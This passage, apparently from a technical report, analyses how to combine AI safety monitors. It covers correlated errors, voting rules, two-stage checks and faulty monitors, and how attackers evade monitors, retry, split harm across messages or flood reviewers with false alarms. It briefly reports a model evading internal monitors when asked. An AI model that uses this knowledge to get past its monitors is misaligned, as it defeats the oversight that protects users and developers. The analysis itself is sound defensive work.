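Two monitors built on the same base model start with the same gaps in their knowledge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The HuggingFace collection covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.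 On HuggingFace, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

On HuggingFace, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models, while models from the same company agreed only 2 points more often. A developer who buys better monitors from different companies may therefore still end up with monitors that make similar mistakes.

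These percentages are not values of ρ, because Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong. Their measure therefore leaves out how often both models err on the same question. Two monitors that both clear a harmful action must have given the same wrong answer, because only one wrong answer is possible.

Training data and labels are another common source of shared mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues used the same collection of exchanges to train their activation probe and their external classifiers, which are separate models that read the text. The probe's labels came from another classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. If a labeling model mistakes some harmful requests for harmless ones, every monitor trained on its labels will tend to do the same. If it also labels the test set, the test will count these mistakes as correct answers.

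The examples used to fit a probe may matter less than expected. When Gorbett and colleagues fitted the two probes in each pair on separate halves of their data, ρ fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other. But the underlying models were still the same and may have learned from much of the same text.

Monitors can also make the same mistake because they see the same incomplete information. For example, the "food flavorings" trick described earlier could fool any two monitors that read only a chatbot's output. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that AI monitors checking payments tended to fail together when they read the same record.

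### Items that are hard for everyone

Even monitors with different training and different inputs can fail together, because some items are hard for all of them. Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, a method proposed to make critical systems more reliable. Several teams would write the same program separately, and the system would run all the versions and take a majority vote. The method relied on the versions failing independently.

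*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs written by students at two universities. All the students worked from the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

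Twenty-three of the programs gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were subtle mistakes in geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can go wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. That oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Even with the largest possible overlap, ρ for these failures is only 0.40, because the first program failed so much more often.

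Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why independent work does not guarantee independent failures. Let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* describes variation in θ as variation in the inputs' "difficulty". Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

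P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, failures are correlated even though the programmers never spoke to each other.

The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose 20% of harmful items are hard, and each monitor misses 80% of these but only 5% of the rest. Each monitor's overall miss rate is 20%. Even if two monitors' errors are independent within each group, both miss 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 13% of harmful items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent across all harmful items. This corresponds to a ρ of 0.56. A third monitor of the same kind would reduce the any-flag rule's misses only to about 10%, because most of the remaining items are hard for it too.

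Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Safety monitors rely on a policy that defines harm, much as the programs relied on a specification, and an unclear policy could mislead every monitor that applies it.

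Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Because the programs' errors were correlated, the extra programs helped less than they would have if the errors had been independent.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Kim and colleagues tested models that answer questions, and most other large measurements of shared error also come from question answering or from judges, which are models that assess a text or an answer. Safety monitors may behave differently, so these results are better evidence that errors can be strongly correlated than of how strongly they are correlated in a particular monitoring system.

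Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a judge had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The label chosen most often by 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey sampling:

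effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average ρ)

For the nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The first five judges provided 1.96. At the same average correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error, so it applies best to weighted scores. In the earlier example of two monitors with normally distributed scores, adding the scores raised recall from 37% to 69% at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the scores have a correlation of 0.4 within each class of items, the two monitors are equivalent to 2/1.4 = 1.43 independent ones, and adding the scores raises recall only to 53%.

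Majority voting in Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. In a simulation where judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Methods that gave more accurate judges more weight, or estimated each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and simulated accuracy across four datasets.

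The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The all-agree rule depends on unanimous flags being trustworthy, and multiplying individual error rates may overstate how reliable those flags are.

Kohli also checked whether hard items explained the result, measuring difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. Grouping the items into three difficulty levels accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy. This does not refute Eckhardt and Lee, because their θ measures how often the programs fail, and the items that divide people may not be the ones that mislead models. Questions with no clear answer don't explain the result alone either, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

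Kohli's figure combines all kinds of error, but a developer of safety monitors would need one effective number for misses and another for false alarms. Neither number would be enough to calculate the any-flag rule's recall, which depends on how often all the monitors miss the same item.

### When every monitor misses

For two monitors, the error rates and ρ determine exactly how often both fail. For three or more, Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose each of three monitors misses 20 of 100 harmful items, and each pair has 10 misses in common, so every pair has a ρ of 0.375. All three monitors miss 10 items if every pair shares the same 10 misses, but they miss none together if each pair shares a different 10.

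| Harmful items caught, out of 100 | Same 10 shared by every pair | Different 10 for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 90 | 100 |
| 2-of-3 | 90 | 70 |
| All-agree | 60 | 70 |

A developer who looked only at the pairs could not distinguish these cases, even though 2-of-3 catches as much as any-flag in the first and no more than all-agree in the second.

To see which pattern real models follow, Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the models' error rates and average correlation predicted 2.1%, so the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high. With only 17 such problems, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. Using each pair's own correlation instead of the average raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for groups of two models, but it fell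 further below the observed rate as Chen added more models.

Chen's explanation is that every model fails on the same few problems. Suppose that all monitors miss the same 5% of harmful items, and that each independently misses 15.8% of the rest, so each misses 20% in total. Under the any-flag rule, two such monitors catch 92.6% of harmful items and three catch 94.6%. Adding more monitors cannot raise the catch rate above 95%.

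The question format also mattered. On 79 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of the 79. With only a few options, a large group will often include a model that guesses correctly. A monitor chooses between only two verdicts, so a large any-flag system may also catch some hard items by luck. But monitors that guess will also flag some harmless items, which adds false alarms.

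### Different families and different kinds of monitor

Choosing monitors from different model families did little to reduce shared mistakes in Kohli's panel. The correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and averaged 0.39 for judges from different families. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

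Gorbett and colleagues studied the question with 15 open-weight models from five families. They gave pairs of models the same factual claims and other statements from five datasets, then counted how often both accepted a false one. With one type of probe, ρ averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, ρ averaged 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

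The joint-error formula shows why lower correlation can help so little. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful items, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if that reduction comes from replacing one monitor with another that misses 25%, joint misses are 9.5%. Joint error rates in Gorbett and colleagues' data varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between family averages. Testing a particular pair is therefore more informative than checking whether the two models come from different companies.

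Developers can also vary the kind of monitor. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes with pairs of text readers, which used the probability that each model gave to answering "yes". They set the thresholds so that both kinds accepted the same share of claims. Pairs of text readers jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, and pairs of probes 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The joint-error rate expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percentage points. The average correlation (ρ) was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for text readers.

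Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, found that a probe was less correlated with an external classifier than two external classifiers were with each other. They used exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract information about weapons, and measured how similarly the monitors ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. Averaging the probe's scores with those of the stronger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the weights for these averages using the test data, which makes every combination look better than it is, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier.

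Both findings can be true because they concern different pairs. Gorbett and colleagues compared a pair of probes with a pair of text classifiers, while Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a text classifier. Probes may share some weaknesses with each other, and so may text classifiers. If so, two probes would still make some of the same mistakes, as would two text classifiers, but a mixed pair could avoid some of these shared errors.

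Gorbett and colleagues correlated errors on false claims, while Cunningham and colleagues correlated scores. Two monitors' scores can be highly correlated simply because both rank dangerous exchanges correctly, so the lower correlation that Cunningham and colleagues found is only indirect evidence of more independent errors. The larger number of attacks stopped is stronger evidence that the probe helped. Together, the results give a developer more reason to pair a probe with a text classifier than to pair two text classifiers from different companies.

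### Measuring dependence on labeled cases

A team can measure shared errors by running all its monitors on the same labeled cases, with the thresholds it plans to use, and recording every verdict. Harmful and harmless cases need separate tables. Suppose two monitors give these verdicts on 200 harmful cases:

| | Monitor B flags | Monitor B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor A flags** | 141 | 19 |
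| **Monitor A misses** | 19 | 21 |

Each monitor misses 40 of the 200 cases, so if their errors were independent, both would miss the same case about 8 times. They both miss 21, so ρ is (0.105 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.41. The team can also read each rule's recall from the table, which is 179 of 200 for any-flag and 141 of 200 for all-agree. It doesn't need ρ to compare the rules on these cases, but ρ helps show whether a second monitor adds little because it is inaccurate or because it repeats the first one's mistakes.

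With 21 joint misses in 200 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 16%, which puts any-flag recall between 84% and 93%. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items. Measuring rare false alarms requires far more cases. If each monitor flags 0.1% of harmless items and ρ is 0.4, a test with 10,000 harmless cases would produce about four joint false alarms. Independent monitors would have about a 1% chance of producing any. A few joint false alarms are therefore enough to reject independence, but too few to measure ρ precisely.

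With three or more monitors, the team should count the harmful cases that all of them miss, since that number can't be worked out from pairwise correlations. Even if the count is zero in a test of 50 harmful cases, the true rate at which all the monitors miss a harmful case could still be as high as about 7%.

The measured ρ depends on which cases the test set contains. Mixing easy and hard cases raises it, and mixing harms that different monitors specialize in lowers it. A single figure is informative only if the test set resembles the harm the team expects to meet, so a separate table for each kind of harm is safer.

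A wrong label can make monitors appear to share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to a test with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of those seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. A team should therefore reread a case before counting it as a shared miss.

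The way a team collects its test cases can hide shared errors completely. If the team labels only items that raised an alert under an any-flag rule, the test set contains nothing that every monitor missed, and the rule's measured recall will be 100%. The set also needs harmful cases found in other ways, such as through user reports, incident investigations or random samples of traffic. Even then, the measured recall holds only for cases like those in the set, and an attacker who searches for shared misses may find many more.

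Unlabeled data can reveal some shared errors too. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, even if no one has labeled which it is. The joint-error rate is at least the share of such pairs. A team could try this with monitors that answer questions, by asking whether an action stays within the user's request and, separately, whether the action goes beyond the request. The method cannot detect monitors that are consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. On three of the datasets, it found only 5% to 39% of the errors that pairs of probes shared.

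## When an adversary chooses what the monitors see

The error rates in the previous sections are averages over a set of items. They predict what a monitor will miss only if future harmful items resemble that set, and an adversary tries to make sure they don't. The adversary may be a user who wants forbidden help or an outsider who plants instructions in a web page that an agent will read. It may also be the monitored model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to.

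### Why average error rates mislead

Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful test items. If the missed items have something in common, an attacker who discovers it can produce as many similar items as they like, and the monitor will miss nearly all of them.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured how much a monitor's performance depends on the attack. The study put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chatbot, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests in several ways. One filter blocked every prompt of one type and none of another, at the same threshold. A probe blocked 89% of the undisguised requests but none of the prompts that a search program had optimized. With the strongest safeguard, a guard model (a language model trained to recognize harmful text), 3% of one program's attacks succeeded and 19% of another's, although the second program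 had only a thirtieth of the first's search budget.

Tests with a fixed set of attacks can hide this weakness. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that almost completely stopped a fixed attack failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defenses against planted instructions that looked strong in fixed tests let up to 50% of adaptive attacks succeed.

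A monitor can do much worse on unfamiliar items even when nobody is trying to evade it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 pattern-matching rules for agent actions. The rules missed 13% of harmful actions overall, but 53% of those in a collection from areas the rules did not target.

### The weakest monitor and the strongest

An attacker can get past the all-agree rule by evading any one monitor, but must evade every monitor with the same item to get past the any-flag rule. On the same set of attacks, the all-agree rule's miss rate is therefore at least as high as the weakest monitor's, and the any-flag rule's is no higher than the strongest monitor's.

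Let *M*ᵢ be the set of harmful items that monitor *i* misses, and *p*ᵢ its miss rate.

- The any-flag rule misses an item only if every monitor misses it. The missed items are the overlap of all the sets *M*ᵢ, and the overlap lies inside each set. The rule's miss rate is therefore at most the smallest *p*ᵢ, the miss rate of the best monitor.
- The all-agree rule misses an item if at least one monitor misses it. The missed items are the union of all the sets, and the union contains each set. The rule's miss rate is therefore at least the largest *p*ᵢ, the miss rate of the worst monitor.

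*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a layered safeguard system, proves the any-flag bound in the same way. Neither proof assumes that the monitors' errors are independent, so both bounds hold for items an attacker has chosen, provided all the rates refer to the same items.

If one monitor misses 5% of harmful items and another misses 30%, any-flag misses at most 5% and all-agree misses at least 30%. If an attacker finds a reliable way past the weaker monitor, all-agree misses everything that attacker sends, while any-flag still has the stronger monitor. Adding a poor monitor can therefore give attackers a new way past an all-agree system, whereas in an any-flag system it adds false alarms but no new way in.

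Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, the attacker has to evade *n* − *k* + 1 monitors at once to keep the number of flags below *k*. With five monitors, that means evading one under all-agree, three under 3-of-5 and all five under any-flag.

The threat of evasion can therefore reverse which rule is better. In the earlier example with two normally distributed scores and a 1% false-alarm rate, all-agree caught 58% of harmful items and any-flag caught 49%. An attacker who makes an item look harmless to one of the monitors creates the same situation as in the specialist-monitor example, where any-flag caught 29%, the sum of scores caught 18% and all-agree caught 8%.

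The any-flag bound guarantees that the system misses no more attacks than its best monitor, but it may not miss fewer. Alotaibi and Ahmed directly attacked four pairs of safeguards in a system where either safeguard could stop a request. The attacks succeeded 66% to 76% of the time, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. Several of the safeguards blocked almost nothing that the attack program produced, so they could add little protection to a pair. When six safeguards were combined, without the guard model, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone.

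When the attacker faced the six safeguards one at a time, 47% of requests got past every one, so separate tests would have predicted a 47% success rate against the combined system. Chance probably explains part of the gap. With no safeguard at all, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests, but not the same ones each time. The correlation between runs was 0.62, so two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. Comparing separate tests in this way would therefore make two useless monitors appear to stop 7% of attacks. A developer has to attack the combined system to learn what it stops.

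All seven safeguards together also refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, while the chatbot alone refused 8%. Only some of these refusals come from the any-flag rule. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The remaining refusals appeared only when the safeguards ran together, because two of them change how the chatbot generates its answer.

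### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently has probability *q* of evading the system, at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. The table below uses two monitors that each miss 20% of harmful items.

| System | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-agree, independent errors | 36% | 74% | 99% | over 99.9% |
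| One monitor alone | 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Any-flag, ρ = 0.4 | 10% | 28% | 67% | 99.6% |
| Any-flag, independent errors | 4% | 12% | 34% | 87% |

On a single attempt, the any-flag rule with independent monitors is five times as hard to evade as one monitor, but after 50 attempts the attacker will probably get through either way. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts than the table shows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same strict standard to the model's own resistance to attack, so for a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if every attempt fails.

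The any-flag advantage lasts longer if the developer limits the number of attempts. Every failed attempt against an any-flag system produces an alert, so a developer who suspends an account after three alerts allows it only three failed attempts, near the left side of the table. The limit works less well if attackers can open new accounts or practice unobserved.

Malware authors have paid to practice against antivirus products. AVCheck let criminals test their programs against many of these products before using them, without raising alarms, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. In *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, announced the seizure of four web domains that offered such services. With such a service, a criminal can search privately for a program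 that every scanner misses and that would therefore get past an any-flag rule. AI monitors are harder to copy when the developer keeps them on its own servers, but an attacker might practice on similar public models.

### Evasions that carry over

How much a second monitor adds depends on how often an item that evades the first also evades the second. If this happens 20% of the time, an attacker who already has items that pass the first monitor needs about five of them to get one past both, or about two if it happens 50% of the time.

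Yang's results show how much the type of monitor can matter. Two language models that judged agent actions each missed 10.5% of the harmful ones, and 5.2% got past both. So an action that one judge missed got past the other about half the time. Only 1.3% of harmful actions got past both one of these judges and the pattern-matching rules, so an action that the judge missed got past the rules about one time in eight.

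Those figures come from a fixed collection of actions, and Yang warns against relying on them when an attacker is looking for actions that the monitors all miss. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules would then add no protection against that attacker, no matter how independent their errors were in the test.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, prompts optimized against one of the six weaker safeguards succeeded against it 72% of the time and against the others 70% of the time. This is not strong evidence of a shared weakness, because several of those safeguards had almost no effect on these prompts. The guard model stopped nearly all of the prompts.

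Evasion can also make an attack less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer graduate-level science questions under two kinds of disguise that attackers had used. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Evading several monitors at once may require heavier disguise. If so, the any-flag rule would reduce the harm from successful attacks as well as their number. However, the two disguises lowered the score by very different amounts, so an attacker may find another that lowers it less.

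### Harm that appears only when the parts are read together

The any-flag rule can raise an alert only if at least one monitor recognizes the harm in what it reads. Suppose one monitor reads prompts, another reads outputs, and an attacker pairs an ordinary-looking prompt with an ordinary-looking output. If either monitor flags the text it reads, it will also flag every harmless conversation that contains similar text.

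Other combination rules offer limited help. If the prompt and the output each look slightly suspicious, adding the two monitors' scores or using all-agree with low thresholds may catch the pair. If both look completely ordinary, the monitors score them as they would a harmless conversation, so no rule based only on those scores can tell the difference.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this weakness led the company to replace its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both sides of a conversation together. Either of the earlier classifiers could block a conversation on its own.

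Cunningham and colleagues compared the two systems by paying outside testers to attack them. The testers looked for a single strategy that would work on eight questions about weapons. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| | Separate classifiers, either can block | One classifier that reads both sides |
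|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Strategies that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusal rate on live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The joint classifier had about half the rate of serious vulnerabilities and about half the refusals, so its better protection did not come from flagging more readily. However, the vulnerability counts are small. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable per query, the joint classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about one time in four.

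The joint classifier also used a larger model to read outputs and cost about 50% more to run. It protected Claude Opus 4, while the separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Cunningham and colleagues do not think this affected the comparison much. Given these differences, the numbers alone are weak evidence that joint reading is better. Testers provided stronger evidence by finding specific attacks that the separate classifiers could not recognize from the text each one read.

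An adversary can also spread harm over time. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal the user's intent, but typically no single message does. A monitor that checks each message alone may have no good reason to flag any of them, however many it checks.

A test of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode also suggests that giving a monitor more information helps. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety problems, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and other safety threats. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across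 the attacks Apollo had shared and a separate set it had withheld.

On the set that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, so the changes did more than patch known examples. It also missed about 2% of the attacks that the original had caught. Running both versions under an any-flag rule would have avoided those new misses, but it would have required a second classifier and produced both versions' false alarms. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's failures. The figure also doesn't measure how well the improved classifier would perform against an attacker who studied it and searched for new attacks.

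Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) notes that giving a monitor more to read can slow it down, make it more expensive and worsen its performance on long inputs. It also gives attackers more places to put text that manipulates the monitor. If several monitors read the same manipulated text, it may fool them all, so a developer could let one monitor read everything and keep another away from untrusted material.

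### Provoking false alarms

An attacker may want to cause false alarms. The any-flag rule's false-alarm rate is at least the highest rate among the individual monitors, and the all-agree rule's is at most the lowest, the reverse of the bounds for misses. An attacker can trigger an any-flag alert by making one monitor flag a harmless item, but has to make all of them flag it to trigger an all-agree alert.

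If alerts go to people, an attacker can use false alerts to hide a real one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 alerts perfectly and becomes less reliable with each one after that. The attacker hides one harmful action behind a series of routine ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the reviewer caught the harmful action every time until the attacker used about 100 routine actions. These results depend on the fatigue Turan assumed, not on observations of real reviewers.

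Turan varied the threshold of a single monitor, but the same reasoning applies to combination rules. Suppose an attacker can write harmless actions that always set off one of three monitors, while the other two each independently flag 10% of them. Under any-flag, every such action raises an alert, so 25 of them use up the reviewer's 25 reliable judgments. Under a 2-of-3 rule, 19% raise an alert and the attacker needs about 130. Under all-agree, 1% do and the attacker needs about 2,500.

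Flooding can disrupt work even without a reviewer. If alerts automatically block actions, someone who plants suspicious text in a shared document could interrupt the work of everyone whose agent reads it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists flooding among the ways to make an oversight system unavailable, along with attacks on the network that reviewers use to intervene.

A developer can limit this damage without giving up the any-flag rule by grouping similar alerts, limiting how many one account can send to reviewers, and automatically blocking accounts after repeated flags. Each of these measures makes flooding harder. Automatic blocking is safe only when the account's owner caused the flags, since otherwise an outsider could use it to lock people out.

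### Faulty and compromised monitors

A monitor can also fail through a software fault or because an attacker has taken control of it. At the extremes, a failed monitor never flags or always flags. Suppose up to *f* of *n* monitors may fail in either way and the rest are always right.

- To catch a harmful item when *f* monitors stay silent, the system must raise an alert on the flags of the other *n* − *f*. This requires *k* ≤ *n* − *f*.
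- To let a harmless item through when *f* monitors always flag, the system must not raise an alert on *f* flags. This requires *k* ≥ *f* + 1.

Both conditions can hold only if *f* + 1 ≤ *n* − *f*, which means *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. Protecting against one faulty monitor of either type therefore takes at least three monitors, and protecting against two takes at least five.

| Rule | Silent monitors it can tolerate | Always-flagging monitors it can tolerate |
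|---|---|---|
| Any-flag, two monitors | 1 | 0 |
| All-agree, two monitors | 0 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-of-5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 |

Two monitors cannot give both protections, because when they disagree, the system cannot tell which one is faulty. Sailors had the same problem with chronometers, and an old saying was to take one or three to sea, but never two.

Engineers have worked out similar rules for sensor networks that watch for a sudden change. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) recommends waiting for *f* + 1 alarms when attackers may control up to *f* sensors and *f* is less than half the total. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) compares this cutoff with higher ones, up to *n* − *f*. In the paper's simulations, *n* − *f* worked better when the change affected every honest sensor, but the paper suggests *f* + 1 when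 no further information is available. The lower cutoff also suits AI monitors if only a few of them can detect some harms.

Even working monitors make mistakes, so a fault in one still hurts performance under a 2-of-3 rule. With the three independent monitors from earlier, each with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, this rule normally catches 90% of harmful items and flags 0.12% of harmless ones. If one monitor never flags, both of the others must, and recall falls to 64%. If one always flags, only one of the others needs to. Recall then rises to 96%, but the false-alarm rate rises more than 30-fold, to 4%. Both outcomes are still far better than an all-agree system that never raises an alert or an any-flag system that raises one on everything.

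*Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) finds that the more compromised sensors a voting rule is designed to tolerate, the worse it performs when no attacker is present.

A monitor that always flags is easy to notice because alerts suddenly increase. A silent one may go unnoticed for months, since most monitors seldom flag anything. Developers can find silent monitors by regularly sending each monitor harmful test items it should flag. A crashed monitor counts as silent or as always flagging, depending on how the system treats a missing verdict.

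Less obvious faults occur too. In Yang's tests, the provider answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches with a different model version from the one Yang requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the model name in each call's record. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through even when the classifiers were sound.

The number *f* has to include monitors that fail together, which *SAGE* warns is likely when they share infrastructure. If three monitors run on one server and the server fails, *f* is three, and a 2-of-3 rule offers no protection. The same is true when an attacker can evade all three, because none of them then flags the items that matter.

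## A cheap check followed by a careful one

A careful monitor, such as a language model that reasons before it answers, may cost too much to run on everything an AI system does. Many developers therefore use a two-stage check, in which the careful monitor reads only what a cheap one has flagged. If the careful monitor's verdict is final, this is an all-agree rule, because an alert is raised only when both monitors flag an item. It produces the same alerts as applying that rule with both monitors reading every item, but costs less.

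The second stage receives only the items that the first stage flagged, so it can clear harmless ones but can't recover harmful ones that the first stage missed. The system's recall therefore can't exceed the first stage's, however good the second stage is.

### Recall, false alarms and cost

Let the first stage have recall *r*₁ and false-alarm rate *f*₁. Let *r*₂ and *f*₂ be the second stage's rates on the items that the first stage flagged. Then:

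- overall recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂
- overall false-alarm rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

These formulas hold even if the two monitors' errors are correlated, because *r*₂ and *f*₂ describe only the flagged items. A developer who has tested the second monitor on all items can multiply the rates only if the errors are independent. If the monitors tend to make the same mistakes, both *r*₂ and *f*₂ will be higher than those tests suggest.

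The average cost per item depends on *e*, the share of items that the first stage escalates (passes on to the second):

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running the first and second monitors once. When harm is rare, almost everything the first stage escalates is a false alarm, so *e* is close to *f*₁.

For example, a cheap monitor costs 1 unit per item and flags 95% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. A careful monitor costs 20 units per item and checks only the items the cheap one flags. It flags 90% of the harmful items it checks and 2% of the harmless ones. Together they catch 85.5% of harmful items and flag 0.2% of harmless ones. The average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 units per item, compared with 20 if the careful monitor checked everything.

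### Why the first threshold is low

A miss at the first stage is final, but a false alarm there only triggers one run of the second monitor. Developers therefore set the first threshold low and accept a false-alarm rate that would be too high if every flag blocked something.

How low the first threshold should be depends on the budget. In the next example, harmless items have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on both monitors. Harmful items average 2 on the cheap monitor and 3 on the careful one, with the same standard deviation. The monitors' errors are independent, and the careful monitor again costs 20 times as much. The whole system may flag up to 1% of harmless items, so lowering the first threshold means raising the second.

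| Harmless items that the first stage flags | Harmful items the system catches | Average cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (cheap monitor alone) | 37% | 1 |
| 5% | 63% | 2 |
| 10% | 73% | 3 |
| 30% | 82% | 7 |
| 100% (careful monitor alone) | 75% | 20 |

When the cheap monitor escalates 10% of harmless items, the pair achieves nearly the same recall as the careful monitor alone, at about a seventh of the cost. Recall peaks when the cheap monitor escalates about a third of harmless items. Beyond that point, it flags so many items that its output adds little evidence.

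Some of the two-stage systems here catch more than the careful monitor alone, because the cheap monitor adds independent evidence that allows a lower threshold at the second stage. If the cheap monitor added no new information, the two-stage system would save money but could not improve recall at the same false-alarm rate.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

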